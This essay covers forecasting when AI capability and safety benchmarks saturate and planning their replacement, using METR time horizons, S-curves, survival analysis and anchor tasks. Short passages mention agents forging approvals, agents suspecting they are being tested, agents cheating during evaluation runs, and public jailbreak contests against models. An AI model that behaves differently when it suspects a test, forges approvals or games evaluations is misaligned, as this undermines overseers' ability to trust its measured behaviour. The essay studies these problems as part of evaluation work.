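The forecast for SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on L, the highest score agents can reach. The best score was 33% in August 2024 and about 75% a year later. If every task is solvable, L is 100%. If agents can't pass the tasks that OpenAI's engineers found seriously faulty, L is about 84%. These two values of L give different curves through the same two scores.

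| | L = 100% | L = 84% | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness k, per month | 0.15 | 0.21 | – |
| February 2026 | 88% | 81% | 81% |
| June 2026 | 93% | 83% | 94 or 95% |

A forecaster who checked the two curves in February would have kept the one with the lower ceiling, but four months later that curve was badly wrong. Models had passed 84%, probably with some help from memorised answers, and scored close to the other curve's forecast.

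A new benchmark has almost no history, so the forecaster has to use k from an older one. This is also risky because k can differ widely between benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro went from 23% to 80% in eight months, which gives a k of 0.32, about twice the figure for SWE-bench Verified. A score takes 18 months to rise from 20% to 80% at the slower rate and less than nine at the faster one.

The best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 65% in late September 2026. It would reach 90% in February 2027 if it follows the same path as scores on SWE-bench Pro, and in August 2027 if it follows the path of SWE-bench Verified. A team that needs four months to write new tasks is already late under the first forecast, but could wait until April 2027 under the second.

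The method doesn't work for a test with only one long task, such as Zero Energy, because no curve fitted to a series of 0% scores would predict a sudden jump to 100%.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

Fitting each benchmark separately wastes information, because the same models take many tests. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, and Epoch AI maintains an index built this way, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives its formula:

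score of model m on benchmark b = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how sharply scores rise around that point. A fitting program finds the values that best reproduce a table of scores. The table can have many gaps if enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

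The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores, so the index's makers have to set the numbers by convention. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out about 14 months apart, so the frontier rose by roughly 1.4 points a month.

With such a scale, a team can use one day's results to forecast when a test will expire. Suppose that on a new suite a model at 140 scores 8% and a model at 150 scores 40%. Fitting the formula to these two scores gives a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 152, so a model would need about 163 to score 90%. If the frontier is now at 150 and keeps rising by 1.4 points a month, it will reach 163 in about nine months.

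The logistic shape is an assumption, though, and it affects the forecast most near the ceiling. A straight line through the same two scores reaches 90% in 11 months and 99% in 13, while the logistic curve reaches 90% in 9 months and 99% in 17. We can't tell from existing data which is better. Lewis cites a comparison in which a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at both ends explained benchmark scores about equally well (86.4% and 86.8% of the variation).

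The index also relies on sparse data. According to Lewis, it draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The formula also assumes a single kind of ability, which is a problem for safety testers. If a company has trained its models heavily on programming, their general scores may rise quickly while they barely improve at, say, manipulating people. A manipulation test would then stay useful for longer than forecast, and a hacking test might expire sooner.

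### Counting doublings

Forecasting from METR's time horizons requires human completion times for every task, but the arithmetic is easier. Since horizons have grown by doubling, the room left in a suite is a number of doublings:

months left = doubling time × log₂( longest reliable task ÷ current horizon )

The longest reliable task is the greatest task length at which the suite still has enough tasks to support a measurement. METR put it at 16 hours for version 1.1 of its suite.

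GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. A 16-hour horizon is seven times as long, or 2.8 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time METR first reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reaching it would have taken about 20 months, until spring 2027. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have taken about ten, until June 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the faster rate as the current one, citing The Information's account of METR's November update.

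In March 2026, METR measured the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it published the result in May. The evaluation's headroom for measuring more capable agents had lasted seven months.

METR fitted the 3.6-month rate afterwards, to data that include the models the forecast was supposed to predict, so the formula shouldn't get credit for the ten-month forecast. Only rates published in 2025 give a fair test. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave three of them within two weeks of GPT-5's result.

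| Doubling time | Available in August 2025? | Forecast end of the room | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days, the long-run rate | Yes | March 2027 | 12 |
| 185 days, the rate in 2024 | Yes | January 2027 | 10 |
| 135 days, the rate in 2025 | Yes | August 2026 | 5 |
| 3.6 months | No | June 2026 | 3 |

Every forecast predicted a date that was too late, including the one made with hindsight. Using the most recent rate removed more than half of the error. Part of the rest came from the starting point. METR later estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, which is 2.2 doublings short of 16 hours. With a doubling every 135 days, a forecast from that estimate would have put the expiry in late May.

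The 16-hour limit was also known only in hindsight. METR announced it in May 2026, for a suite that didn't exist when METR tested GPT-5. The August 2025 suite had less than half as many tasks of eight hours or more, so its limit was probably lower, and a forecaster at the time would have had to guess it.

A second back-test can start from January 2026, when METR published new rates with the enlarged suite. The best model it had measured was Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, which is 1.6 doublings short of 16 hours. METR's doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Counting from the day in December 2025 when METR first published a result for Opus 4.5, these rates predict that models would reach 16 hours in late October, mid-July and early May 2026, respectively. Even the earliest of these dates was about two months too late, although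 this time the forecaster would have had METR's own figures for both the rate and the starting point.

A test meant to rule out a capability expires sooner than this, because ruling it out depends on the top of the confidence interval. For Opus 4.5, that upper bound was 729 minutes, or about 12 hours. At the 89-day doubling rate, the central estimate would take 20 weeks to reach 16 hours, but the upper bound would reach it in five weeks, and evaluators could then no longer exclude a 16-hour horizon.

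Errors in the human times affect forecasts of how long the suite will last less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task takes twice as long as METR believes, the longest task and the horizon both double, so their ratio stays the same. The full error does apply when evaluators compare a horizon with an outside standard, such as a dangerous project that would take experts three months. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast by more than four months at the current rate.

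METR has already based a safety judgement on this kind of forecast. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR tried to estimate an upper limit on what the company's models could do over the next six months. It checked that the model was on trend, extended the trend, and compared the result with the abilities its threat scenarios required. The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. In six months, horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 if they double every seven months, and by more than four if they double every 89 days.

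By the same formula, doubling the length of a suite's longest tasks extends the suite's life by only one doubling time, currently less than four months, however long the tasks were before. Going from two-day tasks to four-day tasks adds the same amount of time as going from one hour to two, but costs far more.

### Survival curves for tests that have ended

Unlike these methods, survival analysis allows for tests that end for some other reason, such as faulty tasks, leaked answers or a maintainer's decision to start again. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. A patient who is still alive after four years is called censored, meaning the researchers know the patient will survive for more than four years but not how much more.

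The standard estimate of the share surviving to time t, called Kaplan–Meier, is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all times i up to t at which a test ended

where nᵢ is the number of tests still in use just before time i and dᵢ is the number that ended then. The inputs are a start date for every test, an end date for those that have ended, and a consistent rule for what counts as an end.

Seven agent tests with known dates are enough to show the calculation, as of December 2026.

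| Test | Months in use | What happened | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's version 1.1 | 3 | METR announced the 16-hour limit | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 4 | Still in use (censored) | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 6 | Maintainers replaced it with room to spare (censored) | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | It saturated | 64% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 10 | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation | 43% |
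| SWE-bench Verified | 18 | OpenAI stopped reporting it | 21% |
| OSWorld | 25 | Scores came close to the ceiling | 0% |

The median life is ten months, the first point at which fewer than half of the tests survive. Treating the two censored tests as having ended on their last recorded day would lower the median to seven months. The table also shows that half of the tests that reach four months expire by ten months, so Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an even chance of lasting until about June 2027. That date falls between the two from the S-curves, but with only seven tests the agreement is weak evidence.

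Kaplan–Meier estimation assumes that censoring is unrelated to how soon a test would have saturated. Benchmark maintainers routinely violate this assumption by replacing tests that they can see are nearing saturation. Terminal-Bench 1.0 would probably have saturated within months, so treating it as an ordinary censored case overstates how long the group as a whole lasted.

The method also assumes that old tests are a good guide to new ones. Akhtar and colleagues' survey of 60 benchmarks gives reason to doubt this. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated. If those benchmarks were a year old on average and kept saturating at the same monthly rate, only about 6% would still be unsaturated after five years, but about 45% of the benchmarks more than five years old were still unsaturated. Either some benchmarks are much more durable than others or recent ones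 saturate faster. Either way, a single survival curve would be misleading, and a team would do better to use a few recent tests of the same kind, even though the sample would be tiny.

### How past forecasts turned out

People have been publishing forecasts of AI benchmark scores for several years. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest that asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores of June 2022, and Steinhardt reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made specific predictions for coding tests later that year, and readers compared them with the real scores in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in January, and by March considered them much too low. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives a median forecast for horizons at an 80%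 success rate and refers readers to surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, MATH (competition mathematics), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Contest, MMLU (exam questions), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 75% | 10 points too high |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes, in May 2026 | More than 5 months too early |
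| Surveyed forecasters, 80% horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes, in May 2026 | About 7 months too late |
| Cotra in January, 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About a work week, in November | Too low by a factor of about 1.7 |
| Cotra in March, 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About a work week, in November | Too high by a factor of about 2.5 so far |

Most of these forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, as did UK AISI, which had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* finds that the plain seven-month trend also underestimated progress, with four leading models of 2025 beating it by one to three months. *AI 2027*, however, assumed that growth would keep speeding up and predicted faster progress than occurred on both measures. SWE-bench Verified passed 85% some time between February and June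 2026, six to ten months after the predicted date.

Cotra's two forecasts show how much a single noisy result from a nearly saturated suite can move an expert's forecast. In January, Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and forecast 24 because progress might have accelerated. The 80th percentile was about 40 hours, so a work week was near the top of the range Cotra considered likely. Then METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra more than quadrupled the forecast, to over 100 hours. By late November that looked too high, and the truth seems to have been between the two forecasts. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had meanwhile switched to a suite with more open-ended tasks, while Cotra's second forecast was about software tasks like those in the old suite.

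Predicting a test's expiry seven months too late is much worse than predicting it seven months too early. A late prediction leaves planners with no test that can rule anything out, whereas an early one means the replacement is ready before it is needed and may lose some of its useful life before it is used. Given this difference and the record, it seems sensible to base the forecast on the fastest rate of improvement that has held for about a year, and to treat the resulting date as the latest date by which the test will expire.

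### Has progress accelerated?

Using METR's 89-day rate instead of its 196-day rate more than halves any forecast, so it matters whether the recent speed-up is real. To investigate this, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only, measured the error in its predictions for the following months, then added one more data point and repeated this. The method suits the purpose because it tests how well each curve predicts, and a curve that fits past data closely can still predict badly.

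Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines predicted these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

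Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate. It judged the curves mainly on their accuracy up to six months ahead and tested none beyond 12 months. A forecast that a suite will stay useful for another 20 months therefore relies on a curve that has not been tested that far ahead.

Lewis suggests that changes in the benchmarks could also explain the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. They also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. There is a similar change within METR's suite. Its easiest quarter consists of very short software steps, and most of the rest are long tasks from HCAST. The trend steepens at about the point where models move from the first kind to the second. If a long task is a chain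 of short steps, a small improvement at each step produces a large improvement on the whole task, so steady progress would look like acceleration once the trend depended mainly on long tasks. Lewis calls this case far from conclusive, since real acceleration would produce much the same results.

Anyone forecasting when a test will expire can often ignore this dispute. If long tasks separate models sharply, scores on a suite of long tasks will climb quickly and the suite will soon saturate, whatever is happening to "true" capability. The dispute does matter when a team applies the rate from one kind of test to another, because a suite unlike METR's may not saturate at the same pace.

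Progress can also jump or slow down. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice the measured horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 could have been as much as a year ahead of the trend, but the suite was too close to saturated to tell. In contrast, ryan_greenblatt recalls reasonable arguments that large increases in training by trial and error would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, when the actual figure was a little over two hours. If developers can no longer expand that training so fast, doubling times could return to seven months, and a suite with two doublings left would last 14 months instead of seven. METR had seen no sign of slowing when it explained why it fits an exponential curve. It added that fitting an S-curve would not help, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny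 differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

### Scores without a natural unit

Lewis's broader objection is that AI capability has no unit, so statements about its rate of growth have no definite meaning. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 30 to 40, but equal gains in a benchmark score may not reflect equal gains in capability. Going from 50% to 60% may take a small improvement on one test and a huge one on another. Treating METR's hours as a natural unit of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours and Opus 4.6's about 12, so that one update would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

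Lewis suspects that the growth is exponential partly because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential gains in hours. On METR's suite, each extra 6% of the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The score and the horizon contain nearly the same information, but progress looks far more dramatic when measured by the horizon.

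This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, but a much smaller one for forecasts of when a suite will run out. A suite runs out when scores reach a certain level, so forecasting the date only requires predicting scores. GPT-5 was 2.8 doublings from METR's limit, or about 17 points of total score, and the forecast date is the same in either unit as long as the trend is steady in both. The problem becomes serious again when evaluators want to know how far a model is from a danger that the suite doesn't test. Saying that a model is "two doublings short of automating research" is closer to a guess than a measurement unless research automation has a known position on the scale.

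### Whether trends carry over to messier work

Nearly all the usable trends come from tasks a program can grade. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train by trial and error, and that other skills may not have sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Even so, METR's trend has become the standard basis for long-range forecasts. The *AI 2027* team, as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, considers it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

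Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. METR hadn't measured all the models, so Naam inferred some of the benchmark-based estimates from Epoch's index. Employees also choose which tasks to give a model, so those tasks may not represent research work as a whole.

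If the gap were a constant factor of 33, or about five doublings, a capability test built from real, messy work would last about 18 months longer than a tidy one of the same length, at a doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, since horizons on OpenAI's real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If so, no fixed correction will work, and messy tests need their own trend, which would take at least a year of repeated measurements to establish.

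The cautious choice of trend depends on the dangerous capability being forecast. Breaking into a network has a clear test of success, and an agent can try again after each failure, so the fast trend for checkable tasks probably applies. Running a long covert operation among people who react unpredictably may be closer to the work Naam describes. An evaluator who applied the slow trend to both would have been badly surprised by Zero Energy.

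### What can be forecast for propensity and safeguard tests

All these methods assume that scores mostly move in one direction, which isn't true of tests of behaviour. How often an agent forges an approval depends on how its developer trained it, and the next release could raise or lower that rate. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 had very different persuasion results, and drawing a line through them would not help predict the result for Fable 5.2. Steinhardt's contest gave an early sign that defences may not improve at the same pace as other abilities. On a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, the best score reached 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%. This was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than forecast.

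Some components of these tests are easier to predict than the scores. The harm rate depends partly on the share of attempts an agent completes, which is an ordinary capability. If an agent attempts 60% of harmful tasks and its completion rate rises from 20% to 80% along the same S-curve as SWE-bench Pro scores, its harm rate will rise from 12% to 48% in less than nine months, with no change in its willingness. A team can therefore forecast when inability will stop keeping the score low, even though it can't forecast willingness.

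Safeguard tests are better for forecasting how many attacks will succeed than when a defence will fail. The expected number of successes is the attack success rate multiplied by the number of attempts. Human attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, 10,000 equally skilled attempts a month should produce about 50 successes, and there is an even chance that the first will come within 138 attempts. Most real attackers are less skilled than the people who took part in the test, but they can share whatever works, so the rate will change. The calculation holds only while attacks resemble those in the test.

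A team can also work out in advance how much evaluation awareness would make a score too unreliable to use. In the earlier example of forged approvals, the measured rate stays above half the true rate until the agent suspects a test in about 56% of runs. A team could stop relying on the score at that threshold. Predicting when a model will pass it is harder, because few developers have published comparable figures for successive models. Anthropic's figures for internal awareness in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are only two points, too few to establish a trend.

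The most dependable way to forecast when a propensity result will expire is to use the date when the company will switch to its next model. The new version can behave quite differently, so the old result will no longer support decisions about the deployed agent. In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 about three months apart. The evaluation's scenarios may remain usable for longer than the scores they produce.

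## Planning replacement, renewal and retirement

Once a team knows when its test will probably expire, it can count back to when work on the replacement has to start. Agents will keep improving during that work, so the replacement has to suit the models available when it launches, which nobody has seen yet.

### Aiming beyond today's agents

If time horizons double every d months and a suite takes b months to build, horizons grow during construction by a factor of

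2^(b/d)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a five-month build, that comes to about 2.6.

Suppose a team starts work on a suite when the best agent's horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, and wants the suite to have two doublings of room at launch. By launch the horizon will be about 105 hours, so the team has to plan for tasks of about 420 hours, which is ten and a half weeks of full-time work. If it planned for tasks of up to 160 hours, two doublings above the starting horizon, the suite would have only 0.6 doublings left at launch, or a little over two months.

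The factor depends on the doubling time, which ErnestScribbler found could vary by up to 10%. That variation would put the factor between 2.4 and 2.9. The analyst also notes that the doubling time could be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which can't be checked from the published data. If progress returned to the older seven-month rate, the factor would drop to 1.6.

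Each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds roughly the same difficulty, except within a range of short tasks where Fithian found that difficulty stays flat. The rule should therefore work for suites of long tasks, although the data behind it stop at 30 hours and this team needs it to hold at 420.

Tasks that long are also hard to time, because a single human attempt would take up nearly half of the five-month build and might fail. The team would have to estimate most of the lengths, as METR did for its longest tasks.

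### How many suites to build at once

When a suite takes longer to build than it will last, a team that builds one at a time will have gaps with no working test. The number it needs in construction is

build time ÷ useful life, rounded up

METR's version 1.1 lasted about three months before METR announced the 16-hour limit. If a suite takes five months to build and lasts three, a team needs two replacements in development at once (5 ÷ 3, rounded up). The schedule below is for a team whose current suite launches in January 2027.

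| Suite | Work starts | In use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Already finished | January to March 2027 |
| B | November 2026 | April to June 2027 |
| C | February 2027 | July to September 2027 |
| D | May 2027 | October to December 2027 |

Work on B has to begin two months before A is in use. Work on B and C overlaps in February and March, and work on C and D overlaps in May and June, so the team needs enough people for two projects most of the time. Each suite has to stay useful through eight months of progress from the day work on it starts, so its longest tasks must be about 4.7 times as long as the horizon on that day.

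The team could instead build one suite at a time and aim for each to last six months, which requires tasks 1.8 times as long. Longer tasks take longer to write and check, so this may not save work compared with a second project. If the build takes more than six months, the team will again need two suites in construction at once.

Running an evaluation also takes up part of the time in which it is useful, so a suite can become outdated before its owners have tested every model they wanted to. According to METR, a full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated. When METR last updated its page in May 2026, it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

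### What buys time, and what it costs

Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, recommends that a new benchmark start with the best models scoring between 0.1% and 10%. On this view, a benchmark that launches with a top score of 80% is already obsolete. El Filali and Bedar also report Press's more extreme "-200%" idea, which is to write questions so hard that models could get three times better and still score zero.

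The S-curve formula gives a rough estimate of how much longer an evaluation stays useful if scores on it start low. The table uses the formula with the two rates of progress seen on the SWE-bench family.

| Best score at launch | Months to 90%, at SWE-bench Pro's pace | Months to 90%, at SWE-bench Verified's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 5 |
| 33% | 9 | 19 |
| 10% | 14 | 29 |
| 1% | 21 | 45 |

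I wouldn't rely much on the bottom row. It depends on the flat early part of the curve, where there is little data, and Zero Energy went from 0% to 100% between one model and the next. The middle rows are more believable. OSWorld started at 12% and lasted about two years, while SWE-bench Pro started at 23% and lasted ten months.

Very hard tasks have a cost that Press's advice leaves out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single task separates the best models:

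discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the task's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far the task has leaked or developers have optimised for it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c and falls as the gap between them grows. A task that every model fails is therefore as useless for ranking them as one that every model passes, at least until the models improve. The owners of a "-200%" suite would learn nothing from it on the day of launch.

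The problem is worse for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a model can fail a test that is harder than causing the harm and still be able to cause the harm. A safety team should add harder tasks only until they are as difficult as causing the harm it is worried about. Below that limit, it makes sense to vary the difficulty, so that some tasks distinguish between today's models and others become useful as models improve.

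Adding tasks of the same difficulty lets evaluators detect smaller differences between agents near the maximum score, though it doesn't keep agents from reaching it. If two models score around 95% on 66 tasks, their scores have to differ by about seven points before luck in the choice of tasks becomes an unlikely explanation. With 264 tasks, they have to differ by about four. Four times the work of writing and running tasks therefore only doubles the precision, and evaluators may not have time to run them all. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly.

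Benchmarks written by experts lasted somewhat better in the 60-benchmark study by Akhtar and colleagues. Esposito and Zhang argue that these benchmarks will also become more and more expensive, because few people can write a problem that the best models fail and still know the right answer. Data from the labour platform micro1, covering more than a thousand professionals, show that this kind of judgement is paid at a premium. Their model is weaker evidence, because its conclusion that replacement gets ever more expensive follows directly from its assumption that the cost of a task rises ever faster with difficulty.

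**Tasks held in reserve.** A team can write more tasks than it needs and keep some unused. If it later suspects that the tasks in use have leaked, it can compare a model's scores on the two sets. Testing a model means sending it the tasks, so keeping the reserve secret takes care. METR uses outside hosts for open models only if they agree to retain no data from its private tasks.

Reserve tasks age even if they are kept secret. With agents' time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year. After a year in reserve, a 20-hour task is about as demanding for the best agents as a two-hour task would have been at the start of that year. A reserve is therefore useful for detecting leaks, but it is a poor way to keep tasks that will still challenge future agents.

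**Regular refreshes.** Replacing tasks on a schedule deals with both leaked and outdated tasks. When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench from recent vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra's perfect score fell by more than half. The new vulnerabilities may have been harder, which would explain part of the drop, but either way the test again had room to measure improvement. However, scores from different editions can't be compared directly.

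**Live attackers.** Fixed attacks become outdated, and people keep inventing new ones. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has run 19 public contests since September 2024 in which participants attack models without knowing which ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's defences 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

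Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes, an average of over $50,000 per contest, not counting staff or computing costs. The results also depend on who takes part. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, made any successful attacks, and they averaged 133 each. A few dozen more experts in the next contest could raise the attack success rate against every model, even if the models hadn't changed. An organiser can correct for this by entering the same older model each time and measuring how much its rate rises.

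### Which convenience to give up

Most of these measures try to make the usual kind of benchmark last longer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that this kind is finished. These benchmarks had four convenient properties: the tasks were text only, a human expert could do them in hours, the answers were easy to grade, and experts were better at them than models. Epoch recommends giving up at least one of these properties.

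Of these options, moving beyond text-only tests takes the least work. Epoch's staff laid out the labelled parts of an IKEA product, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models scored about 40% on a task that seems to take a person well under half an hour. One person can build a test like this in a week.

Evaluations that use longer tasks may also stay useful, though not all kinds do. Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of keeping track of very long texts, where no earlier score had reached 40%. Epoch expected evaluations to last longer if they used long runs of strategy games or the hardest software projects, such as writing a compiler that runs as efficiently as the ones programmers use.

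When tasks are hard to grade, evaluators need judges, and Epoch suggests recruiting them from professions that already judge work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for contestants. A law review or a conference prize committee could do something similar.

Finally, evaluators can give models problems that no human has solved, provided a program can check the answers. A problem is no longer useful as a test once it has been solved, so the most durable tests of this kind are optimisation tasks with no maximum score. For example, PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training, and evaluators can keep using it after the best score exceeds human performance.

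All four choices take more time and money, as Epoch acknowledges. Safety testers have a further constraint, because whatever makes the test harder for agents must also make the harm harder to cause. An agent that fails the IKEA task because it misreads furniture diagrams may still be able to break into a network. Longer tasks are a better fit for testing cyberattacks, and so are tasks that require finding flaws no expert has found, where testers can easily check whether an exploit works. Manipulating people over several weeks is hard to grade in real life, and a version that a program can grade probably leaves out much of the difficulty.

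### Linking old scores to new ones

Every replacement interrupts the record unless something connects the old and new suites. Evaluators usually connect them with a set of anchor tasks, which appear in both suites and allow the scores to be put on one scale.

Suppose model A took the old suite last year and model B takes the new one today. The suites share 40 anchor tasks, of which A passed 50% and B passes 70%. B also passes 20% of the new tasks, which A never attempted. To estimate how A would have done on them, we first convert the pass rates to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the pass rate. The logistic formulas for benchmark scores are straight lines on this scale.

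1. On the anchors, A's log-odds are 0 and B's are 0.85, so B is 0.85 ahead.
2. On the new tasks, B's log-odds are −1.39.
3. If B's lead is the same there, A's would be −1.39 − 0.85 = −2.24, which corresponds to about 10%.

So the best agent has gone from roughly 10% to 20% on the new tasks, without anyone having to run A again. The 10% is a loose estimate, though. With only 40 anchors, and assuming the two models' results are independent, A's true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. A hundred anchors would narrow that to between about 6% and 16%.

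Anchors have to be tasks that both generations sometimes pass and sometimes fail, which means taking them from the harder end of the old suite. Ho and colleagues make the same point about whole benchmarks, since a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Anchors also have to run under the same conditions in both suites. The tasks that Terminal-Bench 4.0 kept from version 3.0 would have made a large set of anchors, but version 4.0 has a longer time limit, so a change in the score on them could come from the agent or from the extra hours.

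Because anchors stay in use longest, they are the most likely to leak. If B had memorized leaked anchors, part of its lead over A would come from memory, and the calculation would underestimate A's ability on the new tasks.

Evaluators can avoid some of these assumptions by running old models on the new suite. METR did this when it moved to version 1.1, which kept about 102 of its 228 tasks unchanged. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed substantial changes to the harness. A team that expects to replace its suite should therefore run each model on a few likely anchors and some reserve tasks while the model is still available.

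### Whether models can write the replacements

If people can't write hard tasks quickly enough, they could have models write them. Kinniment and colleagues tested this in November, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to hand the whole job of designing evaluations to models. The standard was demanding, since a competent design can still be of no use to professional evaluation builders. The hard part is deciding what a failure on the test would show about the world, which takes judgement, and the models' judgement is still weak.

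Models already help with smaller parts of the work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents investigated the suspicious tasks. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and people make the final decision. In safeguard tests, where a success is easy to recognise, trained attackers have done much better than fixed templates.

Another way round the problem is to use something that already exists as the answer. In MirrorCode, agents have to reimplement a working program, so evaluators can check the result against the original without having to devise a solution. This makes very long tasks much cheaper to produce, though MirrorCode itself quickly became outdated.

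Even if AI models could design good tests, a model that writes the test its successor will take might, deliberately or not, leave out what models in its family do badly. Shared habits of style could also make the scenarios easier for related models to recognise. A team that uses AI-written tasks should get them from several developers' models and have people check a sample, although this adds back some of the expense the team was trying to avoid.

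### When to review a test

Teams should decide before they see the scores which signs will trigger a review of a test. Otherwise, people who like a result will find reasons to keep the test that produced it. Most of the useful signs have already appeared in real or worked examples.

| Sign | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The top of a confidence interval passes the longest task | Claude Opus 4.6, at 66 hours with no task over 30 | Stop using failures to rule out a capability |
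| An agent completes a test that consists of one long task | GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | Use the test only to compare time and cost |
| An audit finds faults in tasks that models still fail | SWE-bench Verified | Repair the tasks and regrade, or withdraw the test |
| Models do better on exposed tasks than on private ones | Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's public tasks | Look for leaks and report both scores |
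| The agent suspects a test in more than half of its runs | The forged approval | Stop treating a clean score as good evidence |
| The deployed agent gets a new tool | The email agent's payment connector | Repeat the coverage check |

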